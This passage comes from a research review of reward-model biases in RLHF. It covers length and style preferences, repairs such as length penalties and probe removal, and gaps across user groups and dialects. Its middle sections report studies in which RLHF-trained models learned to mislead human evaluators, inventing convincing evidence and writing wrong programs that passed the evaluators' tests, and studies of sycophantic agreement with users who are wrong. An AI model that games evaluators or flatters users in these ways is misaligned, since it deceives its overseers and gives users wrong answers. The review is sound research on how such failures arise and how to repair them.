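| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain in score came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, probably because answers there were already close to the length limit. This method counts the value of any extra information in longer answers as part of the effect of length, so the 98% is not all padding.

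The length-only reward matched the learned one to within two points, although it contained no information about content. But choosing the longest of eight responses won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those from length-only training. Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the win rates of length-only training fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

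The simulated raters may themselves favour longer answers, so the win rates don't establish that the answers improved. Replacing the reward model with a word counter would have produced about the same result on this evaluation. These reward models were weak by later standards (the WebGPT one ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly), and some newer ones penalise padding in maths, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

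### Do optimised answers persuade people when they are wrong?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people directly. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In the first task, a Llama-2-7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built for this task and another against a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one. The model's reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study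 had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained models' wrong outputs had become more convincing. Evaluators put in no less effort, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

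When answering questions about a passage, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models were correct more often and misled people much less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the experiment. They found that the training code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens, though the full passages average about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Wen and colleagues told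 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that limited information was part of the design, since people often judge with incomplete information, but their own paper doesn't mention the shortening.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

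When Chandna and colleagues withheld the information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that reward hacking, meaning a rising score with falling accuracy, was already absent at this stage. But a score that rises while accuracy stays flat is close to what Wen and colleagues described. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether these answers would have misled people. They also retrained models in only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered.

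The increase in accepted errors was real for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but the replication suggests that it came largely from training in which the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what happens when both models have the relevant text. They are more informative about tasks where the evidence is missing or impractical to check, because training can then reward little except how convincing an answer sounds.

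## Can the preference for style be removed?

Reward models give weight to style because it is easy to detect and usually accompanies quality in their training data, while substance is hard to judge. A developer can reduce the correlation between style and quality in the data, or adjust the score afterwards to remove the effect of style, but neither method makes substance easier to judge.

Even a perfect repair therefore makes the reward model less accurate overall. In the earlier example, the correlation between style and quality was 0.5, and the reward model had a noisy measure of substance, with a noise variance of 1. The best prediction used both style and this measure and explained 57% of the variation in quality, while the measure alone explains 50%. Without style, the reward model makes more mistakes on ordinary pairs and fewer on pairs where the better response is the plainer one,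 so a small loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark doesn't show that a repair has failed.

### Changing the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their reward models by adding counterfactual pairs like those they had used for testing to the training data, then training the models further on this larger dataset. In each added pair, they marked the version with more of the feature, such as jargon, as the loser.

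Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The models' overall score on RewardBench, a standard test, stayed about the same. The gap between models and people in how often they chose the version with more of a feature fell further, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. This gap can close without much improvement in individual choices. For example, two judges who each pick the jargon-heavy version in a random 20% of pairs have no gap, but they disagree on 32% of pairs.

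This method assigns labels by a rule, so they are only as good as the rule. Marking the jargon-heavy version as the loser matches the preferences of readers, who chose it in only about a fifth of pairs, but marking every list as the loser would train the model against their preferences, since they nearly always chose the list. A rule against long answers could also overcorrect, as seems to have happened with the newer reward models that penalise padded but correct maths solutions.

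Another way to change the data is to add responses written for other prompts. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *RRM* (2025) pairs a prompt with such responses and labels the pairs by a rule that a response written for a different prompt loses. A well-formatted answer about tax loses if the prompt was about sleep, so the model can't rely on formatting to predict the label. The method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram of how prompts, responses and labels are related, and the preference data can't confirm that the diagram is correct.

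### Correcting the score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a correction for length into the reward model itself in *ODIN* (2024). Their model has two output layers on top of one shared network. Training pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, while fitting the two together to the raters' choices. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other to train the policy.

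A length penalty is simpler because it needs no change to the reward model:

corrected score = score − λ · length

The developer chooses λ, and the same deduction per word applies to every prompt.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the correction from data. It fits a smooth curve to the scores of many responses plotted against length, then subtracts from each score the curve's value at that response's length. Fein and colleagues tested this method on AlpacaEval prompts with 64 candidate responses each. When they pooled all the responses, the average absolute correlation between score and length across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

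Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to two answers to a factual question, which have 50 and 70 words, and a score of 4.5 to two answers to an essay question, which have 400 and 420 words. The model has no preference for length within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to the four points rises by about 0.01 per word. After the developer subtracts this line, the shorter answer to each question scores about 0.2 above the longer one. This removes the correlation between length and score across the four answers, but the reward model now prefers the shorter answer to each question. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so this new preference affects which answer it selects.

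### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues' own method works inside the reward model. Before the final layer outputs a score, the network represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called an activation and written here as h. To find how the network represents length, the researchers averaged the activations for padded correct answers to maths problems, averaged those for the concise versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p, which they call a probe. They then removed the part of each activation that lies along it:

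h_new = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the new activation has no component along p. The reward model then calculates its score from h_new, without any retraining.

If the final layer is linear, with weights w, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

new score = score − α (w · p)(p · h)

Probe removal is therefore also a kind of length penalty. It uses the network's own representation of length, p · h, instead of a word count, and w · p sets the size and direction of the correction. The correction lowers the scores of long answers if the model rewards what the probe measures (w · p is positive) and raises them if the model penalises it (w · p is negative).

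The five reward models had erred in different directions. On school maths, removing the probe raised the AllenAI model's accuracy with padded correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, close to its accuracy with concise ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B improved from 71.0% to 81.4%, while Skywork-Llama-8B's gain of two points was not statistically significant. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because its preference for padding had hidden its inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones on this test.

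For AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of prompts. They then had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses before and after repair. The length-adjusted win rates below compare each repaired model's picks with the unrepaired model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After calibration | After probe removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe removal |
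|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Probe removal lowered the average absolute correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the picks of four reward models. The AllenAI model's picks got significantly worse, although its correlation came close to zero. On school maths, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

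On RewardBench 2, removing the length probe lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe the repaired models as not inferior to the originals. However, their test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, though the actual loss was much smaller.

The same method largely removed the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Before the repair, hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by between 9 and 31 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The remaining preference for direct answers also depended more on whether the reward model ranked the question correctly. On school maths, Skywork-Qwen-8B had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After the repair, it did so 73.6% of the time on questions it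 ranked correctly and 60.8% of the time on those it got wrong.

However, the right strength of removal, α, differs between models. The researchers also removed the directions for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and its accuracy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to choose α for each model.

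### Why sycophancy resists the same repair

Fein and colleagues built another probe from responses that agreed or disagreed with an answer the user had suggested. Removing it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in most cases, but also reduced agreement with right ones. The figures below are averages over four sets of questions for Skywork-Qwen-8B, one of the models least inclined to agree with wrong suggestions.

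| User's suggestion | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, on questions the reward model could answer | 25.8% | 18.3% |
| Right, on questions it would otherwise get wrong | 43.6% | 25.7% |

The repair lowered harmful agreement by 7 or 8 points, but it also lowered useful agreement by 18 points. The AllenAI model did worse on school maths, where its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and its agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

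To find out why, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish agreement with a user who was wrong from agreement with a user who was right. Given one response of each type, it ranked them correctly 49% to 77% of the time, depending on the reward model (chance is 50%). The same kind of classifier separated long from short answers 84% to 100% of the time. Removing one direction from the activations lowered this range to 51% to 77%.

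These networks thus represent length mostly as a single direction, which the developer can remove without losing much else. The sycophancy probe detects agreement in general, and no single direction clearly marks whether the agreement is justified. When a reward model can't determine the answer, the user's suggestion may be the best evidence available, so a repair that ignores it could discard useful information.

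### Several reward models, or a list of criteria

Developers can also combine several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. This reduces errors that differ between the models but leaves those they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both with variance 1. The error variance is then 2 for one model and 1.2 for the average of five, and it stays above 1 however many models the developer adds.

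Reward models that learned from similar data are likely to share a preference for style. Averaging Fein and colleagues' five models might cancel some of their length effects, which run in different directions, but it wouldn't remove the penalty for hedging, which all five apply. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such ensembles reduce but don't eliminate the exploitation of reward models.

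Written criteria replace a general judgment of quality with a list. For a question about a burn, the list might require the answer to recommend cooling the burn under running water and to explain when to see a doctor. A grader, usually a language model, checks the answer against each item. This makes it easier to see what earns the reward, and an attractive layout earns nothing unless the list mentions it or it influences the grader. But the policy can still exploit items that are easy to satisfy superficially, and it gets no reward for good qualities the list omits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues study such exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

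Developers can update the criteria or penalties during training. If answers become too long, they can raise λ or add a criterion for conciseness, and if answers then become too curt, they can reverse the change. This lets them respond to what the policy writes, but it only helps with features that someone is measuring, and correcting one feature can change others.

### A length penalty that changed more than length

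Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the leading Skywork reward models, with a length penalty of λ per 100 tokens. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, repeating each run four times with different random seeds. They then tested the models on questions with known answers.

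| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Baseline | Unchanged |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would conclude that the penalty had worked, and could easily miss the result in the fourth row of the table. The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Agreement with users' wrong suggestions did not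 change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation moving from length to confidence. Cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but it doesn't establish that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy, which may have a separate cause, such as shorter answers leaving less room to work towards the right one. That would also fit the MMLU result, since a multiple-choice answer takes few words.

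Other features may be linked to length in similar ways. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery in such conversations, although it didn't measurably do so in the training experiment.

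### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair's effects by comparing two policies, one optimised against the original reward model and the other against the repaired one. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature changed other than the one the repair targeted. A feature is spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed.

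| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty in the training experiment counts as harmful substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell. The definition doesn't require that one caused the other. Overcorrection can happen because the repair was too strong, and a weaker version might then work. It can also happen because the feature carried real information about quality, and then weakening the repair usually doesn't help.

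A repair's class can also depend on the data used to fit it. Lamparth and colleagues give an artificial example in which the same method produces contaminated success when fitted to one set of responses and harmful substitution when fitted to another.

### Why can't a fixed test tell them apart?

Developers usually judge a repair on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution, but the policy trained on the repaired scores writes different responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audited response.

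Their proof uses a reward model that adds up three features, of which only one matters. We can call them length, confidence and substance:

- True quality = substance
- Original score = length + confidence + substance
- Repaired score = confidence + substance

Suppose each feature of the starting policy's responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Σ be the matrix of correlations between the features. For a score with weights w, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β has average features Σw/β. Removing length from the score changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the averages change as follows:

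change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with substance) / β

Both correlations are those in the starting policy's responses. The table shows four starting policies, with illustrative correlations and β = 1.

| Length and confidence | Length and substance | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
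| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, repair and audit set, so every score calculated on the audit set is also the same. Yet the outcomes range from success to harm. Adding more features or better labels to the audit doesn't help, because it would still lack information about how the features occur together in the responses of the policy being trained.

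The derivation also shows why the term "substitution" can mislead. The repair doesn't change the reward for confidence, and the change in confidence would be the same whatever the size of that reward, even if it were zero. Confidence rises in the second and third rows because the repair shortens responses, and this policy's shorter responses tend to be more confident. In practice a policy may also learn new ways to score well, but the theorem doesn't depend on this.

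The proof assumes that each conversation has a single turn and that training reaches the exact best policy under the KL penalty, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the scores and features are bounded, which it ensures by cutting off extreme responses. Finally, it assumes that no feature duplicates another and that each can change while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition can fail for features that involve counting, since a five-word answer has little room for bullet points.

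The theorem also requires the audit set to differ from the starting policy's own responses, as it normally does in public benchmarks, which use the same responses for everyone. The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 with the performance of trained chatbots suggests that audit scores give some information about the results of training. But Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

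Tests that only check rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 10. Repairs often change the spread of the scores, so some of their effect may come from stronger or weaker optimisation rather than from removing the preference for style.

### Testing the policy instead

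Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers optimise against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, and examine the resulting responses. Developers should use at least two starting policies from different model families and compare the results with those from optimising against the original reward model. Along with the usual audit scores, they should report correctness, changes in length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, and the spread of the scores before and after the repair.

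A second theorem states that this kind of evidence is enough to identify the class of outcome. That follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classes depend only on the changes in true quality and in the spurious features. Those changes are hard to measure in practice, because many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, don't have known answers as TriviaQA does. The list of features may also be incomplete. The researchers point out that a repair that passes has caused no substitution among the measured features but may have changed others. Their method also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others.

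Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing such preferences and found none that reported all the evidence needed to establish success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported better results from the optimised policy but not the other features that would rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the optimised policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's expressed confidence, although length penalties are especially likely to affect it.

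Counterfactual training has some of the clearest evidence of closer agreement with people, but the improvements in miscalibration and skew were measured on fixed pairs of responses, so they don't show what a policy would write after training on the repaired scores. Calibration and probe removal were tested by choosing the best of 64 responses, which is a harder test because it is a form of optimisation. However, Fein and colleagues took the candidates from one small model and measured length, win rates and correctness, but not whether the selected answers were more confident or more flattering. Even on this partial test, both methods made some reward models worse. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and the later one lists their own probe method among the five with a documented failure.

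Lamparth and colleagues examined the length penalty more thoroughly than any other repair, running full reinforcement learning and measuring confidence, sycophancy and accuracy. They used only one starting policy and one reward model, so a different pair might give a better result.

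## Do reward models treat different groups of users alike?

Most reward models give a response the same score whoever asked for it, so they can't match everyone's choices when groups of users want different things. Suppose 80% of the raters behind a dataset belong to group A and 20% to group B. Raters in A pick the shorter of two answers 70% of the time, and raters in B pick it 30% of the time. The shorter answer wins 62% of all comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scores it higher. Even though nothing went wrong in training, its scores match 70% of A's choices and 30% of B's.

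A reward model can also treat groups differently even when they want the same things. It may be less accurate on a dialect that was rare in its training data. Or members of one group may rate less consistently, perhaps because they care less about the subject, which makes their choices harder for any model to predict.

Researchers first measured such differences in finished chatbots. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), Ryan, Held and Yang compared language models before and after preference training and found that the training had unequal effects across countries and varieties of English. This is only indirect evidence of what the reward model favours, because other parts of the training also affect the result. Later audits have tested reward models directly.

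### Agreement with each group's choices

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited nine reward models with the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between language models and about 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants gave their age, religion and other personal details, said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, and scored the responses they received. Their stated preferences differed most by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants, for example, tended to rate creativity, diversity and personalisation higher.

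To test the reward models, the researchers split each participant's scores into pairs of responses and checked whether the model ranked each pair the same way:

agreement rate of a group = pairs ranked the same way / all pairs rated by the group's members

agreement disparity = highest group rate − lowest group rate

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their scores can be compared even though scores for different prompts have no common zero. The table covers seven of the nine attributes that Li and colleagues studied. The last column gives the number of reward models for which the difference between groups was significant (chi-squared test, p < 0.05).

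| Attribute | Groups | People in the smallest group | Agreement disparity (points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
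| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |

The largest disparities are for religion and English proficiency, which both include very small groups. PRISM has three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, compared with 697 men and 677 women.

### Why the largest gap is too large

Even if a reward model agreed with every group 60% of the time, the observed rates would differ by chance. With n comparisons, the standard deviation of an observed rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100. Agreement disparity compares the highest and lowest observed rates, which in this case come from the groups with the largest sampling errors in each direction. It can never be negative, and it tends to grow as researchers divide people into more and smaller groups.

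In PRISM, the three Sikh participants had 52 exchanges with the language models, and the non-religious participants had 14,049. If each exchange supplied about 2.5 comparisons, chance alone would produce an average disparity of about 7 points across the ten religious groups, but only about 1.3 across the three gender groups. Much of the contrast between religion and gender therefore comes from group sizes.

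The significance tests take group size into account. The differences by religion were significant for eight of the nine models. The exception, RISE-Judge, had a disparity of 10.1 points but a p-value of 0.22, so a gap that large could easily be due to chance. However, a chi-squared test treats every comparison as independent, even though each participant supplied about 20 exchanges. Three people's tastes can shift a whole group's rate, so the evidence is weaker than the low p-values would normally indicate. A better test would shuffle the group labels among participants many times and check how often the shuffled data produced a disparity as large as the real one.

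The differences by location are more reliable, because even the smallest group has 43 people. But they don't establish that the reward models favour some regions' tastes, because participants partly chose what to talk about, and a reward model may be more accurate on some subjects than on others. Li and colleagues suggest that the companies' raters are unevenly distributed around the world, but they acknowledge that preference datasets don't record who supplied each label. They have some evidence that training data matter, since two of the models with the same base model but different training data had location disparities of 8.1 and 5.1 points.

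### Making the scores more equal

Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the views of particular groups. They had GPT-4o and similar models answer questions from a set of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, as members of a given group. Answers written as a non-religious person scored −6.33 on average, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim and −7.23 for a Buddhist. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman. These averages are comparable because the questions were the same for every group. But a language model wrote every answer, and its Buddhist answers may differ from the others in tone and phrasing as well as opinion, so the gaps could reflect style as much as any bias against Buddhist views.

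The researchers used such answers to repair two reward models. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), takes pairs of answers to the same question that imitate different groups and received very different scores, then trains the model further to minimise this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) · average of [r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)]² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term pulls the scores of the two answers together. The second penalises changes in the model's weights θ from their original values θ₀. With λ = 1 the model doesn't change, and with λ = 0 the best solution is to give every response the same score.

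| Measure | Gemma-2B, before and after | Llama-3.2-3B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement disparity, average of nine attributes (points) | 5.9 → 3.4 | 5.5 → 3.1 |
| Accuracy on chat | 94.4% → 88.8% | 91.6% → 81.8% |
| Accuracy on difficult chat | 40.8% → 37.8% | 84.9% → 73.9% |
| Accuracy on safety | 49.9% → 45.4% | 92.7% → 87.5% |
| Accuracy on reasoning | 76.4% → 71.1% | 94.5% → 86.1% |

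Li and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but it reaches 11 points for the Llama model on difficult chat. A loss of accuracy can also shrink the disparity by itself. If a reward model agrees with one group 70% of the time and with another 60%, a repair that replaced half its choices with coin tosses would lower those rates to 60% and 55%, halving the gap but serving both groups worse.

The researchers report that agreement rose for groups with low rates and fell slightly for some of the others, which would mean FaRM does more than add noise. However, they tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. A developer who uses such a repair should publish each group's agreement rate before and after it, because the disparity can shrink either when one group is served better or when another is served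 worse.

### The same text in another dialect

PRISM's groups may disagree about what makes a good answer. Dialect tests try to remove this complication by changing a text's wording while keeping its meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. The paper compared AAL with what it calls White Mainstream English.

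They started with 1,843 pairs of responses from RewardBench, after removing programming questions because translation could break the code. Software then translated the prompts and both responses into AAL by fixed rules. One set of rules changes the grammar, so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier studies, AAL speakers found the results of the grammar rules acceptable at least 91% of the time. Linguistics students who spoke AAL rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

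All 17 reward models were less accurate on the pairs translated into African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was significant for 12 models. In the example about the PIN, one model scored a refusal highest when the text was in mainstream English, but in AAL it gave a higher score to a response that supplied the number.

The models were worse at telling a good response from a bad one when both were in AAL. A fixed penalty for AAL can't explain this loss, because it would apply to both responses and cancel out. Mire and colleagues think part of the reason is that preference datasets contain little AAL. Unnatural spellings produced by the rules may also have made the text harder to interpret. The test also depends on people preferring the same response after translation, which the researchers checked only on a limited sample.

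### Machine translation and human writing

The researchers then translated only the response. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations when the prompt was in mainstream English and by 0.34 to 0.85 when it was in AAL. The gap was slightly smaller with an AAL prompt for 13 of the models, but the user's dialect had little effect on which version scored higher.

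Rule-based translation may account for part of this preference. Chatbots usually answer in fairly formal prose, and applying spelling rules to it can produce text that nobody would write, such as "uploat" for "upload" in one of the printed examples. A reward model that lowers scores for misspellings would penalise this text even if it did not penalise AAL itself. RATE's designers found the same problem when typing errors appeared in only some of their film reviews.

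Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Most were tweets in AAL with mainstream rewrites. Eleven of the 17 reward models scored the AAL version higher, nine of them significantly, and the other six scored the mainstream version significantly higher. Most of the effects were smaller than for the translated text. SOLAR favoured AAL the most, and it had done better on RM-Bench when the correct answer was the plainer one. It may have been responding to the informality of the tweets more than to the dialect.

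But the tweets in this test weren't answers to anything, so the researchers gave the reward models an empty prompt. Reward models learn from responses to prompts, and it's unclear what their scores mean when there is no prompt. The human-written pairs are better examples of the dialect, but the translated pairs are closer to what a reward model scores in practice. Neither result shows which dialect the models would favour in a natural conversation. Mire and colleagues recommend that AAL speakers write complete sets of prompts and responses.

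It is also unclear which variety of English the models should favour in replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one using standard English. Scoring replies in mainstream English higher may therefore match what many AAL speakers want. The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, because people who write in AAL still need correct answers.

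### Does the preference hold across topics?

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models, including second-generation Skywork models and models from the Allen Institute for AI. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both African American Language and standard American English. Both versions of a problem were followed by the same correct answer. If the reward models responded only to meaning, they would give that answer the same score after either version.

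The average difference was significant for eight of the ten models. Five scored the standard English version higher, and three scored the AAL version higher. The direction also depended on the subject. Averaged over the models, standard English had an advantage of 0.43 on programming problems, while AAL had one of 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. There was no clear difference in maths. All of these effects were small, no more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

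Elle concludes that every reward model's preference flips by topic. The published tables don't show this change within each model, because they average either over all topics for each model or over all models for each topic. The average over models also gives more weight to those whose scores vary widely. When the models scored single words, for example, the standard deviation ranged from 0.06 for one model to 3.97 for another. The averages for each model still rule out a consistent penalty for AAL, because two Allen Institute models had opposite preferences on average. One was built on the base version of Llama 8B and the other on the instruction-tuned version.

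A constant shift between the scores for the two versions of a question wouldn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. It could matter when a developer filters data or compares average scores between groups of users.

Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This held for all ten models when Elle combined five dialects, but there were a few exceptions for individual dialects. However, the words in the two lists differ in meaning, and "Calculate" may be a worse answer to the question for reasons unrelated to dialect.

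The results of the dialect tests depend heavily on which part of the text changed:

| Text in dialect | Reward models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and both responses, translated by rule | 17 | Accuracy lower for all, by 4 points on average |
| Response only, translated by rule | 17 | Mainstream English scores higher for all |
| Human-written text without a prompt | 17 | Mainstream English scores higher for 6, AAL for 11 |
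| Question only | 10 | Standard English scores higher for 5, AAL for 3, no clear difference for 2 |
| Single words from five dialects | 10 | Dialect words score higher for all, on average |

Dialect affected at least some of the scores in all of these tests, raising some and lowering others. Only the first test measured whether a reward model can still find the better response, and all the models did worse at this with dialect. Unnatural spelling may have contributed, but Elle's results for language models suggest that it doesn't fully explain the drop. The language models' accuracy on the reasoning problems fell by 3.1 points when the questions were in AAL, but by at most 1.2 points when the questions contained random character errors or had been translated into another language. Elle didn't repeat this comparison with reward models, although developers usually build them from language models.

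### Whose opinions score highest?

In an earlier study, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models' scores with the answers people gave to opinion surveys. The main dataset, OpinionQA, contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center and the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A reward model scores each possible answer to a question, and a formula turns the scores into shares:

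share of an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options

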